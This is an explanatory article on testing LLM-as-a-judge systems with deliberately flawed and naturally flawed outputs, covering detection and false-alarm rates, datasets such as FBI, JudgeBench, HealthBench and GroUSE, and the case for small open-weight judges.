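# Testing automated judges on flawed outputs, and whether small open language models can grade reliably

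## What it means to test an automated judge

Language models write more answers, summaries, code and advice than any team of people could read, and no program can check most of that output the way it would check a sum. Since about 2023, the usual substitute for a human reader has been another language model, which receives the question, the answer and written grading instructions, and returns a verdict. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments. The verdicts feed into leaderboards, training data and decisions about which model to release, so a judge's mistakes can affect all three.

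Here, "judge" means a model together with its grading prompt, because the same model may make different mistakes with a different prompt. Testing a judge, or meta-evaluation, means comparing its verdicts with labels there is good reason to trust, usually ones made by people.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives "What is the primary function of a capacitor in an electrical circuit?" as a typical factual question. A sound answer would explain that a capacitor stores energy in an electric field and releases it when needed. Changing "electric" to "magnetic" makes the answer wrong, since that describes an inductor, but it still reads as fluently as before. If the prompt asks for a mark out of ten for accuracy, a judge that returns 9 and praises the clear explanation has missed the flaw, while one that returns 4 and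 names the magnetic field has caught it. A judge can also identify the error in its written explanation without lowering the mark, which Doddapaneni and colleagues observed in practice.

### Ways of grading

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In practice, judges differ mostly in the type of evaluation.

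The most intuitive type of judgment is a score for a single answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–10 and 0–100. A pass or fail is simpler still, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. It suits cases where the judgment determines the next step, such as accepting an answer or sending it back.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which two chatbots had to explain how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. One produced three near-identical lines about the money supply, while the other covered interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, as judge, chose the second answer and criticised the first as repetitive.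 Comparisons reveal differences too small to show up in marks out of ten, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the winner of a pair may still be a bad answer.

Judgments in one format cannot always be converted into another. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees both side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Passing a test in one format therefore does not show that a judge would pass in another.

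Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a known correct answer given to the judge along with the output. This changes the task from finding an error to comparing two texts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Some of the failures involved elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it.

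### Why small, and why open

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are publicly available. "Open source" is a stronger claim. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two terms because models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come with their weights but not their training data.

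*ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert writing tasks, gives the three usual reasons for using an open model as a judge: lower cost, privacy and a version that doesn't change.

Cost is the reason people mention most, but many teams can afford a single evaluation. The bill is the number of verdicts times the price of reading each prompt and writing each verdict. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices for 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). At those rates, reading 100,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each costs between $30 and $1,000. Cost matters more when every new version of a product needs the same evaluation, or when the judge supplies the feedback signal in training and has to grade continuously.

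For privacy reasons, a hospital, law firm or bank may have no right to send its records to an outside company, which rules out using that company's model as a judge. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests open Qwen3 models as judges with such organisations in mind.

A fixed model version matters most to anyone who wants others to check a result. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards* that companies update or withdraw hosted models, sometimes without notice. A score may then be impossible to reproduce. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) ranks this first among its reasons for excluding proprietary judges. Another reason is that its method needs the probability that the model assigns to each of the ten digits, and hosted services expose only some of these probabilities. However, installing and running a model oneself takes work and requires suitable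 hardware.

That last cost depends on a model's size, which is separate from its openness. "Small" here means at most about 14 billion parameters, the ceiling that Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, set for judges that run on a single graphics processor. Many open-weight models are far bigger. Laddha and colleagues used two, with 120 billion and 397 billion parameters, to supply reference scores, and rented both through a hosted service. Anyone who does the same can still name a fixed set of weights, but has to send the data to an outside service. A larger model can also have a lower price. In the list by Norman and colleagues, the open GPT-oss 120B costs $0.15 per million input tokens, while the open Qwen 3 8B costs $0.20. A claim that "open judges" match proprietary ones may therefore rest on models that few offices could run, so it is worth checking the parameter count.

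### Why the test needs flawed outputs

Counting how often an automated judge agrees with human labels on ordinary outputs is a poor test of the judge when most of those outputs are sound.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged each item of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

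A judge with exactly those two figures would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted all feedback without reading it would agree 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the one exception to the pattern. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the best result of the 14 models, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which comes to about 81.5% agreement. Measured by agreement, the judge that caught the most errors therefore scores eleven points lower than one that accepts everything.

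*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of such leniency. With some probability, the judge applies the criteria and gets the verdict right. Otherwise it guesses, with a bias towards "correct". The share of cases in which the judge applies the criteria then equals its acceptance rate on sound outputs plus its rejection rate on flawed ones, minus one. If those rates are 96% and 25%, the judge applies the criteria in 21% of cases and guesses "correct" about 95% of the time in the rest. Real judges surely fit the model less neatly, but the calculation gives an idea of how rarely a judge may apply the criteria even when its agreement figure is high.

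Jain and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest judges have since become much better at telling right answers from wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96% of the correctness labels in JudgeBench, a set of difficult paired answers. Lopsided test sets are still a problem, however. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that some judges assigned the label "safe" so often that their raw agreement was high but meant little.

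A single agreement figure combines two kinds of error: missed flaws, where the judge passes a flawed output, and false alarms, where it marks a sound output as flawed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test set of 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A in that example sorts the outputs as follows.

| | Judge marks it as flawed | Judge passes it | Total |
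|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is flawed** | 63 (caught) | 20 (missed flaws) | 83 |
| **Output is sound** | 133 (false alarms) | 784 (rightly passed) | 917 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge marks as flawed: 63 of 83, or 76%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it marks as flawed: 133 of 917, or 15%. A rival, judge B, detects 57% of the violations and raises false alarms on 8% of the sound outputs. Plain agreement favours B, by 90% to 85%, and favours passing everything over both, at 92%. Collot and colleagues choose A, because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and for that purpose the gap between the two rates is what counts. A team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer B, which raises 116 alarms to A's 196. (Authors differ on which class they call "positive". Jain and colleagues give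 that name to valid outputs, so the "true negative rate" in their paper is the detection rate.)

The two errors do not cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With that judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, which is too high, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 87%, which is too low.

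A test set made up only of flawed outputs has the opposite problem, because it rewards a judge that rejects everything. Doddapaneni and colleagues used a test close to this. They planted errors in otherwise sound answers and counted an error as missed if the judge, given a reference answer, still awarded full marks. Llama 3 70B missed 5% or fewer in every category, which made it look like the best judge in the group. But the test also included control edits, such as faithful paraphrases, that should not change the grade, and Llama gave full marks to only 13% of those. Much of its apparent skill at finding errors therefore came from grading harshly.

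Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts also cannot replace checking them against labels. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always picks the first answer will be perfectly consistent when runs are repeated. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small local judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

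### Where the method comes from

Tests with planted errors are older than language-model judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a system by its behaviour, without looking inside. Their CheckList method used edits that should leave a model's output unchanged, such as naming a different city in a message to an airline, and edits whose effect should go in a known direction, such as adding an insult, which should not make the message look more positive. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to 25 automatic metrics for generated text, a family that includes older formulas such as BLEU, which mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text. They wrote 34 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality. One changed "Cameron is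 the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", which should lower the score from any metric that measures factual correctness. For several kinds of edit, the metrics' scores did not match people's. The first studies of language models as judges followed in 2023. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 expert votes and as many from the public, and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which people agree with one another. That result did much to make such judges respectable, though it measures agreement on which chatbot answer is better, not how well a judge catches errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work by testing language-model judges on 2,400 edited answers, and the judges available that year missed more than half of the planted flaws on average.

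### The order of work

A test starts with a set of outputs that includes enough flawed ones to estimate a detection rate. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a random sample plus deliberately hard cases, and suggest starting from what must not happen, which people often find easier to spell out than what good work looks like. People should then label the outputs separately for each criterion (one quality, such as completeness or faithfulness to sources) before they see any of the judge's verdicts. The testers should also choose their measures before running the judge, since afterwards they may be tempted to report whichever figure makes the judge look best. They then run the judge with the prompt and format planned for real use.

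After the test, the people using the judge can decide whether to rely on its verdicts alone, correct them statistically, use them to pick out cases for a person to read, or drop the judge. Their decision holds only for the setting they tested, so a new task, prompt or model version calls for a new test. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating a judge as validated because an earlier study validated it on some other task.

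## Assembling outputs with known flaws

A tester who needs flawed outputs can plant flaws or collect outputs in which models have already made mistakes. Planting is quick, and testers know what is wrong with each output because they chose the error. Collected flaws are closer to those the judge will have to grade in use, but someone has to find them. In the programming feedback that Jain and colleagues studied, experts rejected about 7.5% of the items. At that rate, experts would have to read more than 1,300 items to gather 100 flawed ones.

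### Planting flaws: the FBI dataset

Doddapaneni and colleagues call their dataset FBI, from "Find Blind spots" and "Interpretable". The capacitor example comes from it, and most of the steps used to build it appear again in later designs.

The researchers started from 1,809 English prompts in six public test sets and sorted them by hand into four groups, by whether a good answer requires facts, reasoning, close attention to instructions or long-form writing. They took 100 prompts per group, using two maths benchmarks to fill out the reasoning group. They also wrote 200 more instruction-following prompts, because too few in the public sets suited the errors they planned. (They give the total as 500, although these parts add up to 600.) OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered all the prompts, and they used its responses as the unflawed answers. They checked a random quarter of these and judged them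 largely correct.

The same model then inserted the flaws. For each of 22 kinds of error, it received an answer and an instruction to introduce that error and explain the change. The researchers read a quarter of the results in each category and reworded the instruction until they were satisfied.

| Quality affected | Kinds of flaw | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence, comprehensiveness | 528 |
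| Factual accuracy | similar but wrong fact, wrong name, wrong number, negated fact, added falsehood, missing fact | 483 |
| Instruction following | doing less than asked, doing more, ignoring the format, breaking the sequence, false assumptions | 379 |
| Reasoning | miscalculation, miscopied number, wrong final result, wrong unit, wrong formula | 494 |
| None (control edits) | paraphrases and other harmless changes | 516 |
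| **Total** | | **2,400** |

A factual flaw can be a single wrong digit, such as 1887 instead of 1987. For a reasoning flaw, the model might replace the formula for the area of a circle, πr², with 2πr, which gives the circumference. Another kind of reasoning flaw changes only the final result, so that it contradicts the working. One instruction-following prompt requires a four-line poem containing the words "peace", "sky", "race" and "ground". A poem that leaves out "ground" doesn't fully follow the prompt, even if it is otherwise good.

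GPT-4 Turbo sometimes introduced a different error from the one requested, and sometimes described a change it had not made. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted a flaw as valid only if it deserved a lower mark. If the intended error was missing or wrong, they were to correct the text by hand.

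Some of the control edits were failed attempts at a flaw, which the students had marked as harmless. The rest were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had instructions to keep every fact, and people checked a sample of these. The failed attempts are better controls because the same model made them in the same way as the successful flaws, so the two differ only in whether they damage the answer. A paraphrase rewrites the whole answer in another model's wording, so a judge that marks it down may be reacting to the style.

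### Damage by degrees

An FBI answer either has the flaw or does not. That suits a pass-or-fail judge, but a judge that gives marks out of ten should also deduct more for a serious error than for a slight one. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested for this by asking a model to damage reference texts at six levels. Level 0 is a faithful paraphrase, which serves as a control edit, and level 5 is severe hallucination, or made-up content. If a scoring method works, its scores should fall as the level rises. Rank correlation measures how closely the scores follow this order, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no relation.

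This design needs no human labels, because the level named in the prompt serves as the label. It therefore depends on the model producing worse text at level 3 than at level 2 every time. Eigler and colleagues stopped at six levels because finer ones are hard to describe without overlap. Somewhat reassuringly, the results barely changed when they reworded the damage instructions five times in a test on Czech question answering.

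### Small edits that people have confirmed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, looked for the smallest edit that should change a verdict. They worked with one kind of flaw, scientific claims that go further than the evidence. In the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin," changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, while deleting "may" makes the claim stronger without widening it. They used four types of scope edit, three types of strength edit and five types of control edit, such as reordering clauses or changing the format.

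One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked that each edit had changed only what it was supposed to, and the judges came from a third. Three people decided what counted as a flaw. They saw each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and said whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit stayed in the test only if the majority agreed that it had its intended effect, and the researchers dropped any type of edit on which the three agreed less than 75% of the time.

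This check confirmed 246 of 288 flaws but only 96 of 190 control edits. Most of the rejected control edits were meant to pad a sentence without changing its meaning, but the model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence did not show. In a first batch of 46 padding edits, the majority judged that 31 had changed the claim. Rewording the prompt three times did not help, but an automatic filter for a list of such phrases cut the number to 5 of 46 in a new batch.

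Even then the annotators disagreed. One thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, but the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped both types of padding. Control edits evidently need human checking as much as flaws do, and an edit that everyone accepts as harmless may be harder to find for texts longer than these single sentences.

For each judge, Chen and colleagues report the share of flawed edits after which its verdict changed and the share of control edits after which it stayed the same. The first resembles the detection rate and the second resembles one minus the false-alarm rate, except that they compare verdicts on two versions of a sentence. Both figures are needed because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would have the same average, 50%.

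Seven judges graded every sentence on a numerical scale, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the control edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the controls but changed for only 31.9% of the flaws. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most flaws, at 56.1%, followed by Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano 30B at 44.7%. Meta's open Llama 4 Scout caught the fewest, at 9.3%. Part of that spread comes from differences in strictness, since Scout's verdicts stayed the same for 98% of the controls and Haiku's for 92%.

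All seven judges were better at noticing wider claims than stronger ones, though for one of them the difference was negligible. The averages were 38.3% and 26.2%. A change from "some" to "all", or a similar change of quantifier, altered the verdict 44.5% of the time, and the removal of a hedge only 21.0%. A judge of research summaries or medical advice would need to catch both. (The abstract also reports that asking a model for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this effect as not measured.)

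### Errors planted in medical answers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rubric grading by planting errors in long answers to medical questions. In rubric grading, a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria written for the question and adds up the points. With help from clinicians, they listed 13 types of error that earlier research had documented in medical AI, such as wrong doses and missed contraindications (reasons a patient should not have a treatment).

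OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models first had to agree that an error type suited the answer, since a dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main experiment, then planted one error. A program checked that the edit stayed within the limit for its error type. A dosage error could replace at most six tokens, while a fabricated study could add up to two sentences. Next, a language model checked that the error was present, mattered clinically and read naturally. If an edit failed, the model that planted the error had one more try before the researchers discarded the pair. Planting errors in answers from three benchmarks cost $317 in model fees, less than half the cost of grading.

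Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then looked at 117 of the pairs. For each pair, two reviewers independently judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they answered yes 80% of the time. One edit replaced acetaminophen or ibuprofen with aspirin in an answer about a child's ear infection, and both reviewers said this could harm the child. Another edit credited a correct figure about hair transplants to a study that does not exist. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent. The two reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs for the nine error types that give a wrong fact or instruction, but on only 36% for the four that exaggerate or add to what the answer already says.

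In most pairs, the flawed answer and the original received the same score. On OpenAI's HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 applied them, the original scored higher in 31% of pairs, the two tied in 58%, and the flawed answer scored higher in 11%. On HealthBench Professional, 89% of pairs tied. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. The results varied widely by type of error, as these HealthBench examples show.

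| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Pairs in which the original scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait when they need care | 100% | 73% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 34% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 19% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 16% |

The middle column is rough, with only 18 reviews per type. Still, reviewers called a wrong dose or threshold consequential every time, and these were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. Farrow and colleagues suggest that doctors writing a rubric can foresee that an answer might recommend the wrong treatment, but cannot list every number it might get wrong. If no criterion mentions the dose, the judge has no reason to check it. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open GLM-5.2,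 also gave tied scores more often than any other result, so a better judge does not make up for a missing criterion.

A separate experiment shows how much the criteria matter to a small judge. Farrow and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MedHallu, an existing medical dataset, and measured how often each judge scored the correct one higher, counting a tie as half. With a general rubric that asked for things like medical accuracy and completeness, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, reached 58% and GPT-4.1 reached 79%. With detailed rubrics that spelled out the expected facts, they reached 79% and 83%, which closed most of the gap between them.

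These were favourable conditions, however, because the models that wrote the detailed rubrics were given the rest of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. Each detailed rubric was therefore in effect a reference answer split into parts. On the hardest pairs, a much simpler program that checks whether one text supports another did nearly as well when given the same abstract.

Adding a criterion for each of the 13 error types to the HealthBench rubrics also helped, and the judge then caught 91% of the fabricated evidence. But it often called genuine studies fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

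### Flaws that models make themselves

The easiest way to collect natural flaws is to ask a model questions whose answers a program can check. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. They kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs in which the judge should prefer the right answer.

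One of the questions is how much information a noisy channel can carry when its total output power is 2 and the noise accounts for 1 of that. The signal must account for the other 1, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits. In the wrong answer, GPT-4o used the right formula but with the total output power in place of the signal power, and got 0.79 bits. Both answers are short, confident and laid out the same way, so a judge has to work through the problem to tell which is right.

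Tan and colleagues took both answers from one model because the errors might have been easy to spot if a strong model had written the right answers and a weak one the wrong answers. A judge could also have learned to prefer the strong model's style, and judges tend to favour their own answers. The drawback is that the questions are difficult for GPT-4o by design, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge.

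Some correct answers had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. A judge might then have picked the right answer in a pair for a trivial reason, or had to choose between two correct ones. The researchers therefore used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to check the content of each answer, and discarded those where its verdict differed from that of the automatic check.

This kind of check covers only the final result, so an answer that reaches the right result by faulty reasoning still counts as correct. It also works only for questions with checkable answers, which rules out most summaries and advice.

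For other kinds of output, experts have to mark the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified the specific errors in it. Researchers can therefore check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. With only right-or-wrong labels, a judge that rejected a wrong proof because of a valid step would still score as correct.

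*FindTheFlaws* contains both natural errors and deliberate ones. Recchia and colleagues obtained some of the flawed solutions by prompting models to introduce errors, and experts then reviewed these and rewrote some of them. Anyone testing how a judge handles natural errors would need to separate the two kinds. PRM800K is a far larger source for mathematics, which Recchia and colleagues describe as 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions.

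LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark, covers failures to follow instructions. Each pair contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that departs from it, and the labels depend only on that, not on which answer a reader might prefer. Tan and colleagues illustrate this type of comparison with a request to rewrite "A salesman is giving a presentation" in gender-neutral language. One answer changes only "salesman", while the other also turns the presentation into a slideshow. With such labels, a tester can pair a plain answer that does what was asked with a more attractive one that does not. A judge that favors polish will then choose wrongly. Ordinary test data often hides this habit because the more polished answer is often also the better one.

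### What goes wrong

A test set whose flaws are too obvious can make a judge look better than it is. MedHallu rates each incorrect answer easy, medium or hard, depending on how many of three strong models failed to spot it. When Farrow and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the general rubric, it scored 93% on the easy pairs and 64% on the hard ones.

Filtering out obvious errors by keeping only those that certain models miss makes the remaining set unusually hard for those models. An edit can also be too slight to introduce a flaw. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a model turned single observations into general statements, for example by changing "the method improved" to "the method improves". The annotators confirmed only 26 of 45 such edits as flaws.

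Flawed and sound outputs may also differ in ways unrelated to the flaw, and a judge can respond to those differences. In MedHallu, about half of the correct answers referred to "our findings" or something similar, since they came from research abstracts. Very few of the incorrect answers did, because a model had written them. Farrow and colleagues therefore left out 510 of the 1,000 pairs.

Chen and colleagues measured how common such clues are. They trained simple predictors to pick the answer in each pair that the dataset marked as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public datasets used to test judges and similar scoring models, the predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

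In RewardBench, one of the four, a precaution backfired. Because judges tend to prefer long answers, its designers made the better answers no longer than the worse ones, according to Chen and colleagues. As a result, the shorter answer is the right choice in 60% of pairs. The lowest figure, 55%, was for RM-Bench, whose designers wrote every pair in three different styles. The highest, 67%, was for human votes on MT-Bench, though it is unclear whether this reflects a flaw in the dataset or people's preference for answers of a certain length and format.

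In a fifth dataset, by some of the same authors, each label came from how the text had been generated, and the predictors were right 99.6% of the time. A judge could agree with those labels almost perfectly without understanding the text. Running a predictor like this on a new test set takes little effort. If it scores well above chance, high agreement with the labels is weak evidence of the judge's ability.

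The model that plants the flaws can also be one of the judges under test. In FBI, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sound answers, planted the errors and then served as a judge. Chen and colleagues avoided this overlap by using separate model families. Which model plants the errors may matter less than one would fear. When Farrow and colleagues had three different models plant errors in the same HealthBench answers, the judge scored 60% or 61% each time, counting ties as half. None of the three was related to the judge, though, so the experiment did not test a model grading its own edits.

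Outputs assumed to be sound may contain errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for FBI, because they only check whether the altered answer scores lower than the original, and any earlier error is in both. That is reasonable for the detection rate, but not for the false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the supposedly sound answers contain a real error, a perfect judge will flag that tenth, and the tester will record a false-alarm rate of 10%.

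Farrow and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked medical answers against search results. They chose 380 pairs the rubric had scored as ties, and the search-based check flagged the planted error in about 78% of them. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so there is no way to know how many of those flags were false alarms rather than real mistakes by o3. A tester who plans to report a false-alarm rate should have people check all the sound outputs, or at least all those the judge flags.

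Finally, the flaws in the test may occur in different proportions from those in real use. On HealthBench, with the same judge and rubrics, a test containing only wrong treatments would have given a detection rate of about 60%, and one containing only wrong thresholds about 16%. Because an overall rate means little without the list of error types behind it, it is better to report each type separately, so that readers can weight them by how often they expect each one.

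The overall share of flawed outputs also affects how many of a judge's alarms are correct. Judge A from the earlier example detects 76% of flawed outputs and raises false alarms on 15% of sound ones. In a test where half the outputs are flawed, about 84% of its alarms are correct. If only 7.5% are flawed, as in the programming feedback, about 30% of its alarms are correct, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same. A team that saw only the 84% figure would overestimate how often the alarms are correct when flaws are rarer.

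How easily a judge catches a planted flaw also depends on the answer around it. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers by three models and found that the judge caught more of them in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model, than in those by o3. This was partly because o3's answers were typically more than twice as long, and errors were easier to miss in longer answers. It is therefore best to plant flaws in outputs from the system the judge will grade.

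### Whether planted flaws predict natural ones

A judge that catches planted flaws may not catch natural ones as well. A planted flaw is usually a single wrong detail in an otherwise good answer, while a natural flaw may affect the whole answer, as when a model misinterprets the question. Farrow and colleagues accept that their planted errors are less representative than real ones, but used them so they could change one thing at a time.

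Eigler and colleagues tested whether planted flaws and human ratings rank automatic metrics in the same order. They used seven older metrics, including BLEU, each in several configurations, but no language-model judges. For each configuration, they measured how well its scores matched human ratings of real outputs and how well they matched the damage levels in texts with planted flaws.

The rankings agreed closely for questions about Czech and Slovak topics in the original languages, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.96. Correlations varied much more for summarisation, from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model had damaged the texts and how it was prompted. For English-to-Czech translation, they were between 0.28 and 0.49. Eigler and colleagues suggest that ranking these systems was harder because they are all fairly good. Correlations for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation reached 0.95,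 partly because one metric, ROUGE, ignored Cyrillic letters in its default setting. It performed very poorly on both tests, which made the rankings easier to match.

Someone choosing a judge is more likely to be in the second situation, with several decent candidates that differ by a few points. Planted flaws may well expose a useless judge, but these results give less reason to trust planted flaws to pick the best of a good group. The results also concern only the order of the metrics. Even if two tests rank judges identically, a judge that catches 60% of planted flaws might catch 30% or 80% of natural ones.

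For a new task, Eigler and colleagues advise collecting a small number of human judgments to check that the planted flaws are a fair substitute for natural ones. A tester could run every candidate judge on the planted flaws and on a few dozen natural flaws that people have labelled. If the judges rank in roughly the same order on both sets, the tester can use the planted set to find which types of error each judge misses, and the natural set to roughly estimate the detection rate to expect in use.

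## Getting human labels on several criteria

Natural flaws can only test a judge once people have labelled what is wrong with each output, and a single overall mark does not record that. Suppose an answer based on company documents covers everything a customer asked but misquotes the refund period, and a person and the judge both give it 3 out of 5. The person may have deducted marks for the wrong refund period and the judge for a clumsy opening sentence. If so, the marks agree by coincidence, and the judge will probably pass a better-written answer with the same mistake.

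Overall grades can also give too little weight to the qualities that matter most. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people's overall preference scores under-represent factual accuracy. A judge could match such scores closely and still be poor at catching false statements. Labelling each criterion separately avoids both problems, provided the criteria are defined well enough for people to tell them apart.

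### A worked case: GroUSE

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) evaluates answers that a model has to base on a set of documents. The model must cite a document for every statement. If the documents do not answer the question, it should say so, and may add related information. The paper lists seven ways such an answer can fail and defines six quality criteria to cover them.

| What goes wrong | Criterion that should drop | Scale |
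|---|---|---|
| The answer includes irrelevant information | Answer relevancy | 1–5 |
| The answer leaves out relevant information | Completeness | 1–5 |
| A citation is missing or wrong | Faithfulness | pass or fail |
| The answer distorts a document or makes an unsupported claim | Faithfulness | pass or fail |
| The answer rightly says the documents have no answer, then adds unrelated facts | Usefulness | pass or fail |
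| The answer wrongly says the documents have no answer | Positive acceptance | pass or fail |
| The answer responds although the documents have no answer | Negative rejection | pass or fail |

The definitions also specify what should not affect each score. For relevancy, labellers should ignore whether a statement is true and whether anything is missing. For completeness, they should ignore irrelevant additions and faulty citations. Without such rules, one labeller might penalise a false sentence under three criteria and another under only one.

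Some criteria don't apply to every response. If the documents contain no answer, annotators can't judge how completely a response covers it, so they should label completeness "not applicable". Relevancy gets the same label when the response only says that the documents have no answer. If annotators had to give a number, a response that rightly declines to answer might get 1 out of 5 for completeness and look like a failure.

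Muller and colleagues used these criteria to derive 16 types of test, each with an expected label or range for every criterion. Seven types contain a good answer and nine contain a flawed one. In two of the seven, the documents contain absurd claims and the answer reports them accurately, which tests whether a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the documents. They wrote one test of each type for each of nine questions, for a total of 144, and added a tenth set for developing the judge's prompt.

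One question asks how Pluto and Neptune are related. According to the documents, Pluto completes two orbits of the Sun in the time Neptune takes to complete three. Suppose an answer includes all the relevant facts and cites them properly, but swaps the two numbers. This fits the test type in which an otherwise correct answer distorts its sources, and only one label should change.

| Criterion | Correct answer | Answer with the numbers swapped |
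|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | 5 | 5 |
| Usefulness | not applicable | not applicable |
| Faithfulness | pass | fail |

The two criteria about whether the question can be answered also stay the same. The expected labels settle in advance whether completeness should drop because the correct numbers are now missing. A judge that fails the answer on faithfulness but also lowers the other scores has detected a problem without identifying what it is. Muller and colleagues observed the reverse mistake when they ran RAGAS, an evaluation tool, with GPT-4. It gave an answer about Pluto that included irrelevant but accurate facts a faithfulness score of 0.75, when the correct score was 1.

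One person built the dataset, so the expected labels needed a check. Seven people graded the answers, with two graders for each, using the same definitions and a reference answer. The two graders agreed on 92% of labels, from 88% for completeness to 97% for usefulness, and graders gave the expected label about 96% of the time. Only one of the seven knew the task beforehand, which suggests that the definitions were clear. But the flaws were clear-cut by design, and Muller and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out answers of middling quality. With nine tests per type, a single failure lowers a judge's pass rate for that type by 11 percentage points.

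### Pass or fail, or a scale

A pass-or-fail label suits a criterion where one fault is enough to fail the output. It doesn't distinguish a forgotten citation from an invented fact, so a tester who cares about the difference also has to record the type of fault.

A five-point scale shows how much is wrong only if labellers agree on what each point means. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a scheme with a separate question for each criterion and a written definition of each point. In the question about completeness, for example, "not generally" means that less than half of the necessary information is present.

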